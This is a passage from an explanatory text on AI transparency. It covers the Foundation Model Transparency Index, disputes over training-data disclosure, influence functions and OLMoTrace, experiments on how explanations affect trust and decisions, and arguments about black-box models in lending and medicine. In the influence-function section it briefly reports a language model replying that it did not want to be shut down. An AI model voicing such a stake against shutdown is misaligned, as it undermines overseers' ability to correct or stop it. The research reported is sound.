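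The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, which the paper's abstract gives as 40. Much of this drop came from changes in the index. The researchers replaced many of the indicators and made several harder to meet. Four of the 13 companies were new, and they scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from about 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the overall average.

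Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. This also affects the scores, because companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

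IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing data, computing power and other inputs, perhaps because business customers ask for this information before they buy. Publishing a model's weights didn't guarantee openness about data, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out the memorised answers described earlier.

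### Knowing what is in the data but not why

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that more detailed lists of sources would make companies accountable. A list shows what a dataset contains but not why the developer included it. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run web crawlers, and nobody outside the companies knows how the crawlers select pages. Orr cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites run by English-language institutions. He adds that when developers document their decisions afterwards, they tend to make improvised choices look orderly, so readers don't notice that the developers could have chosen differently.

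Somebody at the bank made such a decision about the loan data by choosing to count a payment one day late as missed. A summary that mentioned only "payment records, 2015–2020" would hide this choice, and even a full datasheet might include the rule without the reason for it. Gebru and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They wanted dataset creators to fill in datasheets by hand, hoping the questions would make them think about their choices while they could still change them.

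Orr's objection is weaker for readers who only need to know what a dataset contains. A photographer who wants to sue, or a hospital that wants to know whether a model was trained on medical journals, doesn't need the developer's reasons. Current summaries serve these readers poorly because they leave out the contents as well as the reasons. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares such disclosures to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

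### Privacy, copyright and trade secrets

Privacy is one of several reasons developers have to say little about their data. The loan dataset holds the savings and payment records of real people, and publishing it would harm them. But describing a dataset doesn't require releasing it. The bank could reveal that half of the missed payments came from one weekend without naming any borrowers, and developers can fill in the EU's form without giving any personal information.

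People who ask whether a developer trained a model on their data may not get an answer. NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* describes requests that researchers sent under California's privacy law to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. None of the responses addressed the specific question about training data for generative AI.

Copyright gives companies a stronger motive for secrecy, since a precise list of sources could become evidence against them. Anthropic settled one case over its training data for $1.5 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked California's lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. The request is understandable from OpenAI's side, but one of the EU summary's stated purposes is to help rightsholders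 enforce their rights. A company has a defence if its use was lawful, and secrecy about unlawful use only keeps the owner from discovering it.

Courts can demand more than the public summaries contain, but they may not get it. In September 2026, a federal judge in California considered Meta's list of the magazines it had used for training, which contained nine issues from a 17-year period. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

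The trade-secret argument is that the choice of data is now a large part of what makes one model better than another. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for exact details, such as the share of each source and the rules for filtering it, but neither law requires them. It is less convincing for the names of well-known websites, which rivals have probably crawled already. xAI has also published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, and Kieran Maynard points out that it did so without signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. A regulator could examine truly sensitive information in confidence, as the Court of Justice allowed in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

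### Tracing an output to the training data

A summary covers a whole dataset, but someone may want to know which training examples led to one particular output. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Suppose the refused applicant's score of 20 comes from 100 past borrowers with the same two problems, of whom 20 repaid. Removing one of the 80 who defaulted would raise the score to 20.2 (20 out of 99), while removing one of the 20 who repaid would lower it to 19.2 (19 out of 99). Each repaid loan therefore has about four times as much influence on the score as each default.

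Retraining a large model for every example would take far too long. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

Here f(x) is the output for the case x, z is the training example to remove, and n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) measures how the model's error on z changes with a small change in each of the model's adjustable numbers, and ∇f(x) measures the same for the output. H describes how sharply the average training error curves as those numbers change. If it curves sharply, removing one example barely changes them. For the loan score, the formula gives changes of +0.2 and −0.8 points, which are very close to the true values.

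Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched real retraining for simple models, but Basu and colleagues later showed in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that they can be badly wrong for deep networks. Researchers also have to approximate H for large models, because it would have 10<sup>18</sup> entries for a model with a billion adjustable numbers.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic searched part of the training data of language models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate which passages most influenced their outputs. They examined one model's reply that it didn't want to be shut down. For a small model, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the largest, they involved related themes like survival and AIs with humanlike emotions. The method can therefore find sources that don't match the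 output word for word, but nobody could retrain a model of that size enough times to check the estimates.

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built a simpler tool called OLMoTrace for its own OLMo models. It searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that exactly match part of an output, prioritises long and unusual matches, and shows the documents within seconds. If a language model wrote in a loan recommendation that "one missed payment triples the risk of default", the loan officer could see whether the sentence appears in a central bank's report or an anonymous forum post.

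OLMoTrace's developers warn that a match between a model's output and a training document doesn't prove the document caused the output. The model might have produced the same words without it, or learned the claim from paraphrases that an exact search would miss. The tool is better suited to checking quotations and facts than to explaining a judgement such as "refuse".

Both methods need the training data itself, and influence functions also need the model's adjustable numbers. The Allen Institute publishes both for its OLMo models, so outsiders can check its results or build their own tracing tools. For GPT-6 Astra, only OpenAI or someone it gave access to could do the same. Knowing that the data includes "text from Common Crawl" isn't enough to search it, because an outsider would also need the editions, the filters and all the private sources. Even a successful trace would need provenance.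 The loan bank could use influence functions to trace a score of 70 to the 500 false entries, but it would need the dates on those entries to tell that they were false.

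## What people do with explanations and with disclosures

A loan officer deciding whether to follow the bank's model could receive SHAP scores for each applicant, a statement of the model's accuracy, a description of the past loans it was trained on, or only the model's score for the applicant. Researchers have run many experiments on how such information affects understanding, trust and decision quality. Understanding usually means being able to predict the model's output. Trust means how often people follow the model, or how much they say they trust it. Decision quality means how often their final answers are right. An officer who follows every recommendation shows complete trust but is right only as often as the model is.

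### Highlighted words or stated accuracy

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) compared an explanation directly with a disclosure. They asked people recruited online to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. A simple model did this with 87% accuracy, while people on their own did little better than chance. Some participants saw the model's answer with the ten words it weighted most heavily shaded in blue, which is a form of feature attribution. Others saw its answer with a sentence stating its accuracy. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

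| What people saw besides the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The model's answer and two similar reviews from the training data | 69.7% |
| The model's answer and the shaded words | 72.5% |
| The model's answer and its accuracy | 74.6% |

The explanation and the disclosure improved decisions by similar amounts, though nobody received both. Shading words without showing the model's answer helped only slightly. Every group would have done better by copying the model's answers.

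The shading seems to have worked mostly by making people follow the model more often, not by showing them when it was wrong. People who saw it followed the model on 78.7% of reviews. Given their accuracy, this means they accepted about 79% of the model's correct answers and 74% of its wrong ones. Even when Lai and Tan shaded words at random, people followed the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more than with no shading.

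A statement of accuracy can have the same effect. Lai and Tan told another group that the model was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, and these people still followed it more often than people who received no figure. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on stated accuracy, with 3,793 participants in total. Participants guessed whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. In the main experiment, some groups were told that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in an earlier test, and others received no figure. All groups saw the same predictions. People who were told 90% or 95% switched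 to the model's answer more often than the rest, while a figure of 60% or 70% made little difference. These participants therefore took more notice of the number than Lai and Tan's did. They may also have trusted their own judgement of dates more than people trust their ability to spot fake reviews.

Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. After 20 cases, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of them, and stated accuracy then explained only 1.4% of the variation. In another experiment, participants learned that the model had been right on just 55% of the first 20 cases. After that, whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90% made no detectable difference. All these results concern trust, not decision quality. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) later found that a model's stated and observed accuracy both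 affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in single predictions did.

A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so the model's published accuracy could influence them for much longer than it influenced Yin's participants. But a clearer figure doesn't guarantee that people will use a model better. In a loan prediction task, He and Buijsman explained a system's accuracy with familiar analogies, which can make the figure easier to understand. People still relied on the system too little, perhaps because they overestimated their own ability.

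### Knowing when to distrust a prediction

If the loan officer knows only that the model's overall accuracy is 70%, they can expect mistakes but can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested two kinds of information about single predictions. In their first experiment, 72 people guessed whether adults in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, education and occupation. For each of 40 cases, they guessed first, then chose between their own guess and the model's prediction. Half of them also saw a confidence score, the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

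People who saw the model's confidence scores relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally in all cases. But seeing the scores didn't make people's final answers more accurate. On average, people scored 65% by themselves and the model scored 75%. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, so even when they had good reason to doubt a prediction, they had no better answer of their own.

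In the second experiment, nine people saw SHAP scores as coloured bars instead. Their trust was no more selective than that of people who had seen neither bars nor confidence scores, and their accuracy didn't improve. An experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result for confidence scores may not carry over to the bank, because loan officers sometimes have information the model lacks. An officer who remembered the weekend in 2019 when the payment system failed would have a good reason to overrule the model about some missed payments.

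### Showing people how the model works

The bank could give its officers the complete rule instead of information about single predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight. Some people saw how many dollars it added or subtracted for each feature, and others saw only its output. Every version made the same predictions.

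In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the workings of the two-feature model understood it best, as measured by how well they predicted its output. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had the eight-feature version with hidden workings, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely the two groups followed the model. Both groups would have made better estimates by accepting its predictions unchanged.

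The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this rule corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference was fairly small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 other people and lower prices.

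The later experiments suggest that the visible workings distracted people from the odd apartment. When people had to make their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared. So the bank wouldn't necessarily have to hide its table from officers if it flagged unusual applications and asked officers to record their own view first. A regulator is in a different position, because they can study the table at leisure rather than use it in the middle of a decision.

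### Heat maps and a biased diagnosis

The most direct test of whether explanations help people notice a faulty model was in medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

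Two cases came without AI, and the clinicians' accuracy on these was 73.0%. In six others, they saw a model's predictions. Three of the six came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models, for example, gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A random group of 226 clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model, and the other 231 saw only its predictions. The table shows how their accuracy changed from the 73.0% they achieved without AI, in percentage points:

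| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it, and the heat maps didn't reliably reduce the harm. Among clinicians using the biased model, those who saw heat maps did about 2 points better than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range is from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

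The heat maps did contain evidence of the bias, highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Heat maps had helped students spot the snow in the wolf and husky experiment, but those students had studied machine learning, and their task was to judge the classifier. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and they saw only three biased predictions among six. A bright patch over a bone also shows that the area influenced the model's prediction, but not how. A table of error rates by age, like the one a model card should contain, might have revealed the problem more plainly, but the trial didn't test one.

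Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts this study among the more reliable in its field.

### Newer evidence and language models

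Larger collections of studies mostly confirm these results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 27 articles on tasks in which people choose among fixed options. People who received a model's advice with explanations did better than those who worked unaided (4,589 participants), but adding explanations to the advice produced only a small further gain (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

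Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations based on similar cases. People may still prefer one type to another. In one study, 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual images higher than LIME and another attribution method for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But they could have been just as satisfied with an explanation that didn't help them make better decisions.

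Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 papers. People working with generative AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. The advantage was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. However, in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

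This doesn't overturn Haag's result. Haag compared advice with and without explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that differ in many other ways, such as the task and the strength of the AI, and they call the finding exploratory. Explanations from language models may still be more useful than heat maps. They can include facts and arguments about a case, which a person can check or learn from even if the model reached its answer in some other way. Such an explanation might help a loan officer make a better decision without telling the applicant why the model recommended a refusal.

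Some other evidence suggests that explanations can help people who don't know a subject well. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that laypeople interpreting radiology reports gave more accurate answers when the AI's advice came with an explanation. These readers had more to learn than the neurosurgeons did, so both results could be right.

Explanations have a more consistent effect on what people say about a model, though not a large one. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. In a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* found that trust was more closely related to how accurate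 people thought a system was than to how well they felt they understood it.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at visual explanations of AI decisions with and without text from a language model. The text raised their sense of understanding by 0.47 standard deviations and their trust by 0.39. Nearly all the increase in trust went together with the increase in perceived understanding. Perceived understanding is different from being able to predict the AI's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants could predict their model's output, but this didn't help them notice the three-bathroom apartment.

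### Who reads documentation, and why

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, found that laypeople could use a description of a model's training data. They turned a datasheet's questions into a page with short answers. In their first study, they interviewed 17 people, who gave low usefulness ratings to facts about who created, funded and maintained the dataset. Anik and Bunt removed these facts, although an auditor would want them.

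In the second study, 27 people read such pages about four imaginary systems. Nine had some training in machine learning, and ten had no technical background. The pages on bail decisions and facial expressions described data with obvious problems, such as small samples and too few people from some groups. The pages on university admissions and speech recognition described more balanced data. Participants gave the systems with more balanced data a median trust score of 31 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 26.5 for the others. The median fairness scores, on a scale from 4 to 28, were 22.5 and 17.5. Training in machine learning made no significant difference, but with only eight to ten people in each group, the study could have detected only large differences.

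Some of the gap may come from the systems themselves, since people might distrust an algorithm that recommends bail decisions whatever its data. Every group saw a page, so the study also can't show whether describing the data raises or lowers trust overall. In interviews afterwards, 22 of the 27 people said their trust depended on what the page contained. The other five trusted the systems more merely because someone had published the information, which a company with poor data could exploit.

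Two-thirds of participants found the demographic information most influential. One said that if a university rejected them, they would check how many people from their own country were in the data. All participants wanted the pages for high-stakes decisions, but 22 saw no need for them for things like video recommendations. Laypeople may use information about data when they receive it but not think to ask for it, as the interviews by Schmude and colleagues also suggest.

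*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) describes interviews with ten AI practitioners about tools that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. The researchers concluded that the main audience was people who build models rather than people who use them, and then surveyed 31 developers about the tasks they needed such tools for. At the bank, the credit team might use one, but a loan officer would have little reason to. Similarly, hospital teams that buy software may read model cards that clinicians seldom open.

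### Contesting a decision

None of these experiments measured whether an explanation or a disclosure helps someone overturn a wrong decision. Most participants played the loan officer, not the refused applicant. A 2024 study by Anik and Bunt came closer by looking at how descriptions of training data could support people's critiques of AI systems, but writing a good critique of a system is different from winning an appeal against its decision.

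The bank could test this on refused applicants, some of whose files wrongly record a missed payment. It could randomly assign them to three groups, sending one a counterfactual, another the list of features with their own entries, and the third only the refusal. It could count how many false entries each group disputed and how many refusals it had to reverse. The bank should also count unfounded appeals, because a machine learning expert Anik and Bunt interviewed worried that listing a dataset's problems would make people complain whether or not the system was fair.

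The experiments on disclosure also cover less than the documents companies publish. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no one had conclusively tested whether information about a model and its performance, of the kind in a model card, is useful and to whom. The experiments by Lai and Tan and by Yin and colleagues tested a single accuracy figure, and a page of error rates by group might help people more or overwhelm them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included a group that saw several performance figures for an algorithm, but all the algorithm's advice was correct, so the study couldn't show whether the figures would have led people to accept bad advice.

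Little is known about what happens as people gain experience with a model. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. None varied this feedback experimentally. A loan officer who sees explanations every day and eventually finds out which borrowers repaid might learn to recognise the model's mistakes, or might stop reading the explanations.

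## Whether proven performance can replace an explanation

A loan officer or a doctor with a well-tested model may not need to know how it works. Some philosophers and medical researchers think good test results can justify relying on a model nobody understands. Others think people also need to know the reasons for a decision, at least when it is serious. These arguments can be tested on the refused loan applicant and on a hospital that wants to buy a tool for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. The tool is a complex neural network, and its supplier has plenty of test results but no reliable account of how it reaches a diagnosis.

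### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already depends on things nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are right to use a treatment that good trials support, even if nobody knows why it works.
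2. Theories about why a treatment should work are often wrong, so trials are better evidence.
3. A diagnostic model is like a treatment in these respects.
4. Doctors may therefore use a model that good trials support, even if nobody can explain it.

The evidence for premise 2 is strong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than those who took neither. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a recent systematic review, reports the same argument as a reason not to require doctors to understand the inner workings of AI.

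London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy. Suppose a complex tool detects 90 of every 100 pneumonia cases and an interpretable one detects 85. A hospital that chose the interpretable tool would miss five more cases. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and a tool helps patients only if doctors act on it. If doctors acted on 80% of the complex tool's correct alerts and 95% of the interpretable tool's, they would treat 72 patients using the complex tool and about 81 using the interpretable one. The reply depends on doctors acting on the interpretable tool's alerts more often, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect so large a difference.

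London argues that not every good accuracy figure is enough. Regulators should limit each model to the tasks for which tests have established its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. London also wants trials to compare the model with standard care and measure results that matter to patients. An AUC from a developer's own documents, like the one Epic gave hospitals for its sepsis model, would not meet this standard.

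### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why performance can justify belief. According to their "computational reliabilism", a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a program calculates doses of chemotherapy. The doctor can't follow the calculation but can rely on four kinds of evidence:

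- comparisons of the program's results with known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model
- the record of successes and failures in building and using such programs
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also object that an explanation method is itself a program, so a doctor who relies on one still has to decide whether to trust it. The objection works well against a heat map whose accuracy nobody has checked, but less well against a counterfactual, which the bank can check by running the model once more.

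Reliability justifies believing a result, but Durán and Jongsma say it isn't enough to justify acting on that result. Suppose a program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. So a hospital that trusts its pneumonia tool still has to decide what doctors should do after an alert.

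Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that a model can stop being reliable. They imagine one that correctly treats a certain postcode as a sign of more serious cancer because a toxic factory is nearby. Five years later the factory closes, but the model still relies on the postcode and so overestimates how serious local patients' cancers are. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal this overtreatment. They add that many models change as they receive new data, whereas aspirin always works in the same way.

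Another concern is that a recommendation can hide value judgements. A model that recommends chemotherapy may assume that a longer life is worth more pain. In a trial that measured only survival, the treatment would count as a success even for a patient who would have preferred comfort.

The case for relying on performance therefore has premises that may hold in one place and fail in another:

| Premise | At the bank | At the hospital |
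|---|---|---|
| Someone can find out whether the model was right | Only for approved applicants | Often, through further tests, but overtreatment can go unnoticed |
| Conditions stay as they were in the tests | A recession could change who repays | A new scanner or different patients could change the error rate |
| The average result is what matters | Yes for the bank, but not for an applicant with a false entry on file | Largely, when the hospital is choosing between tools |

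Mittelstadt notes that explanations may be irrelevant where errors do little harm. When errors do serious harm, people have more reason to want both an explanation and the most accurate model. They may not be able to have both, so high stakes don't settle whether proven performance can replace an explanation.

Recent work on medical AI also treats performance as only part of what justifies trust. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a panel of international experts compared five cases and agreed that people should promote only warranted trust in medical AI. Assessing whether trust is warranted involves practical questions as well as evidence about the system. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* similarly criticises attempts to define trustworthy AI by technical conditions alone.

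### Explanations that give the wrong reasons

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that even someone who wants reasons might do better without a bad explanation. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but a doctor can't tell from it whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia, the outline of the heart or some quirk of the image. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, and would keep explanation methods mainly for developers and auditors looking for faults.

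By this reasoning, the hospital should ask the supplier for results from similar hospitals before it asks for heat maps. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a more recent review, also cautions that SHAP and LIME don't by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes. The argument is about current methods, so it could weaken as they improve. Researchers can already test some explanations of language models by changing the models' internal activity and observing what happens.

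Babic and Cohen (2023) raise a more basic objection in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They call methods such as LIME and SHAP "insincere-by-design", and compare them to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the prisoner's lack of one as the reason. The pattern is real, but it may have had nothing to do with the judge's decision, so a prisoner could spend a year earning the diploma and be refused again.

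In a similar example with numbers, an imaginary law school uses a neural network to select applicants by their college grades and LSAT scores. A simple linear imitation of the network agrees with it about typical applicants. But for someone with an LSAT score of 175, the imitation puts the minimum grade average at about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4. The school could have used a simple model instead of the network, which would have meant misjudging 9 of 150 applicants rather than 6.

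Babic and Cohen go too far when they treat different explanations for different people as a sign of insincerity. In the loan model, a missed payment takes 20 points off one applicant's score and 60 off another's, so a bank that told each applicant the right number would be truthful to both. A counterfactual that the bank has checked on its real model is also true of that model. Their objection is strongest when someone presents reasons drawn from an imitation of the model as the reasons for the actual decision.

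The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has suggested that a bank needs only to give a legitimate reason that fits the facts, whether or not that reason led to the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply that people need the actual reason in order to plan. For example, the bank could truthfully tell the loan applicant that their savings were low, which is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan. But because the missed payment caused the refusal, the applicant would still be refused after spending two years saving.

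Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen favour interpretable models, but only as a default that developers can depart from if there is evidence that a complex model is more suitable. They don't conclude that good test results are enough. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy to make the reasons for decisions visible.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also do well on average by relying on a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. Suppose the supplier tested its pneumonia tool at a hospital where half the patients are too ill to leave their beds, so staff X-ray them with a portable machine. Of these patients, 80% have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the rest. A tool that flagged every portable X-ray and no others would be right for 85% of patients. At a hospital that used portable machines for everyone, and where 30% of patients had pneumonia,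 the same tool would flag every patient and be right for only 30% of them.

The second hospital would find the fault if it tested the tool before buying it. An explanation might expose the fault earlier, if it highlighted a mark that the portable machine leaves on its images. So this example supports local testing as much as explanations.

A real case challenges the view that testing is enough. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a model trained on past pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because they came to hospital sooner and received faster, more focused treatment. A test on other past patients would have confirmed the pattern. But if a hospital had sent patients with asthma home because the model rated them low-risk, they would have lost the treatment that had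 lowered their risk. Experts noticed the problem because they could see the rule the model had learned.

London responds that the model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that doctors should not use it to decide who needs care unless someone has tested it for that purpose. This is right in principle, but the test would require finding out how patients with asthma fare without the extra treatment, which a hospital couldn't ethically withhold. The bank has a milder version of this problem with the people it refuses. An explanation is especially valuable in such cases because nobody can observe the outcome that matters.

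The philosopher Robbins doubts that explanations can help even here. Robbins argues that they are useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could write ordinary rules instead of using machine learning. But people often know that some considerations are unacceptable without knowing how to weigh the others. A bank may be certain that ethnicity shouldn't count and still need past data to work out whether a missed payment should take 20 or 60 points off an applicant's score.

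### What the bank owes the applicant

So far the question has been how to get accurate decisions. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a claim to reasons because of their position in institutions that have power over them. Her argument can be set out like this:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to look after themselves within such institutions.
2. This means planning around the rules and objecting when someone applies them wrongly or when the rules are unfair.
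3. People can do neither without knowing what the rules are and what is supposed to justify them.
4. Institutions therefore owe people explanations, at least for decisions that matter.

This argument applies well to the loan applicant. The bank could truthfully say that 45% of the people it refuses would have repaid, but the applicant couldn't use that figure to plan, and claiming to be among the 45% wouldn't be grounds for an appeal. Zerilli likewise says in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explanations matter when someone needs to know how a decision was reached in order to challenge it.

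A loan applicant can dispute a false entry after seeing only their own record, without an explanation of the model's decision. They do need an explanation to predict whether correcting the entry will get them the loan, or to object that the bank gives missed payments too much weight.

The argument is weaker in a hospital. Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on the tool, so a doctor can look at the X-ray or order another test. In a loan refusal, the bank applies its own rule, and the applicant has no independent test to take. *A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities* warns that consent becomes a formality when patients can't understand the logic of an AI-generated treatment plan. Durán and Jongsma answer that patients mainly need their doctor to explain the possible treatments and their risks, not the algorithm. That seems right when the doctor can check the diagnosis,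 but it is less convincing when a model ranks the treatments by undisclosed values.

### The charge of a double standard

People also explain their own decisions badly. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness without being able to say how, and London compares such judgement to the output of a neural network. A prejudiced judge may give respectable reasons for a harsh sentence. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that it is a mistake to assume human decisions can be effectively inspected, or to demand more transparency from medical AI than from people. It can seem unfair to ask more of a model than of a loan officer, who may refuse someone and give a short reason afterwards.

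Babic and Cohen accept that judges often don't know their true motives. The law tolerates this, they argue, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But a simple model can supply the actual reasons for its output, so people can reasonably demand them. This reply works for the loan bank's four-row table, but much less well for a large language model, whose account of its own reasoning can be as unreliable as a person's. The bank could still switch to a simpler model, but whether it is reasonable to demand this depends on how much accuracy would be lost.

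There are other reasons to treat models differently from people. A loan officer's bad habits affect only that officer's customers, while a fault in the bank's model affects every applicant. Models are also much easier to test. The bank can rerun an application without the missed payment to see whether the model's decision changes, but it can't make a loan officer forget the missed payment. It is therefore fair to ask for evidence about a model that nobody could provide about a person.

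The charge of a double standard is more persuasive when the hospital compares the tool with its radiologists. It can give both the same X-rays, as London recommends, and count the mistakes. If the radiologists miss more cases than the tool and can't say which of their judgements are unreliable, the tool's lack of explanations is a weak reason to reject it.

Comparing many decisions can also reveal problems that the reasons given for individual decisions don't show. In one of Babic and Cohen's examples, a racist judge justifies long sentences by saying that the defendant showed no remorse, but gives this reason only when the defendant is Black. Each explanation looks acceptable by itself, so someone would have to compare the judge's sentences by race to discover the discrimination, just as a regulator would compare a model's error rates by group.

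### Why the rules are what they are

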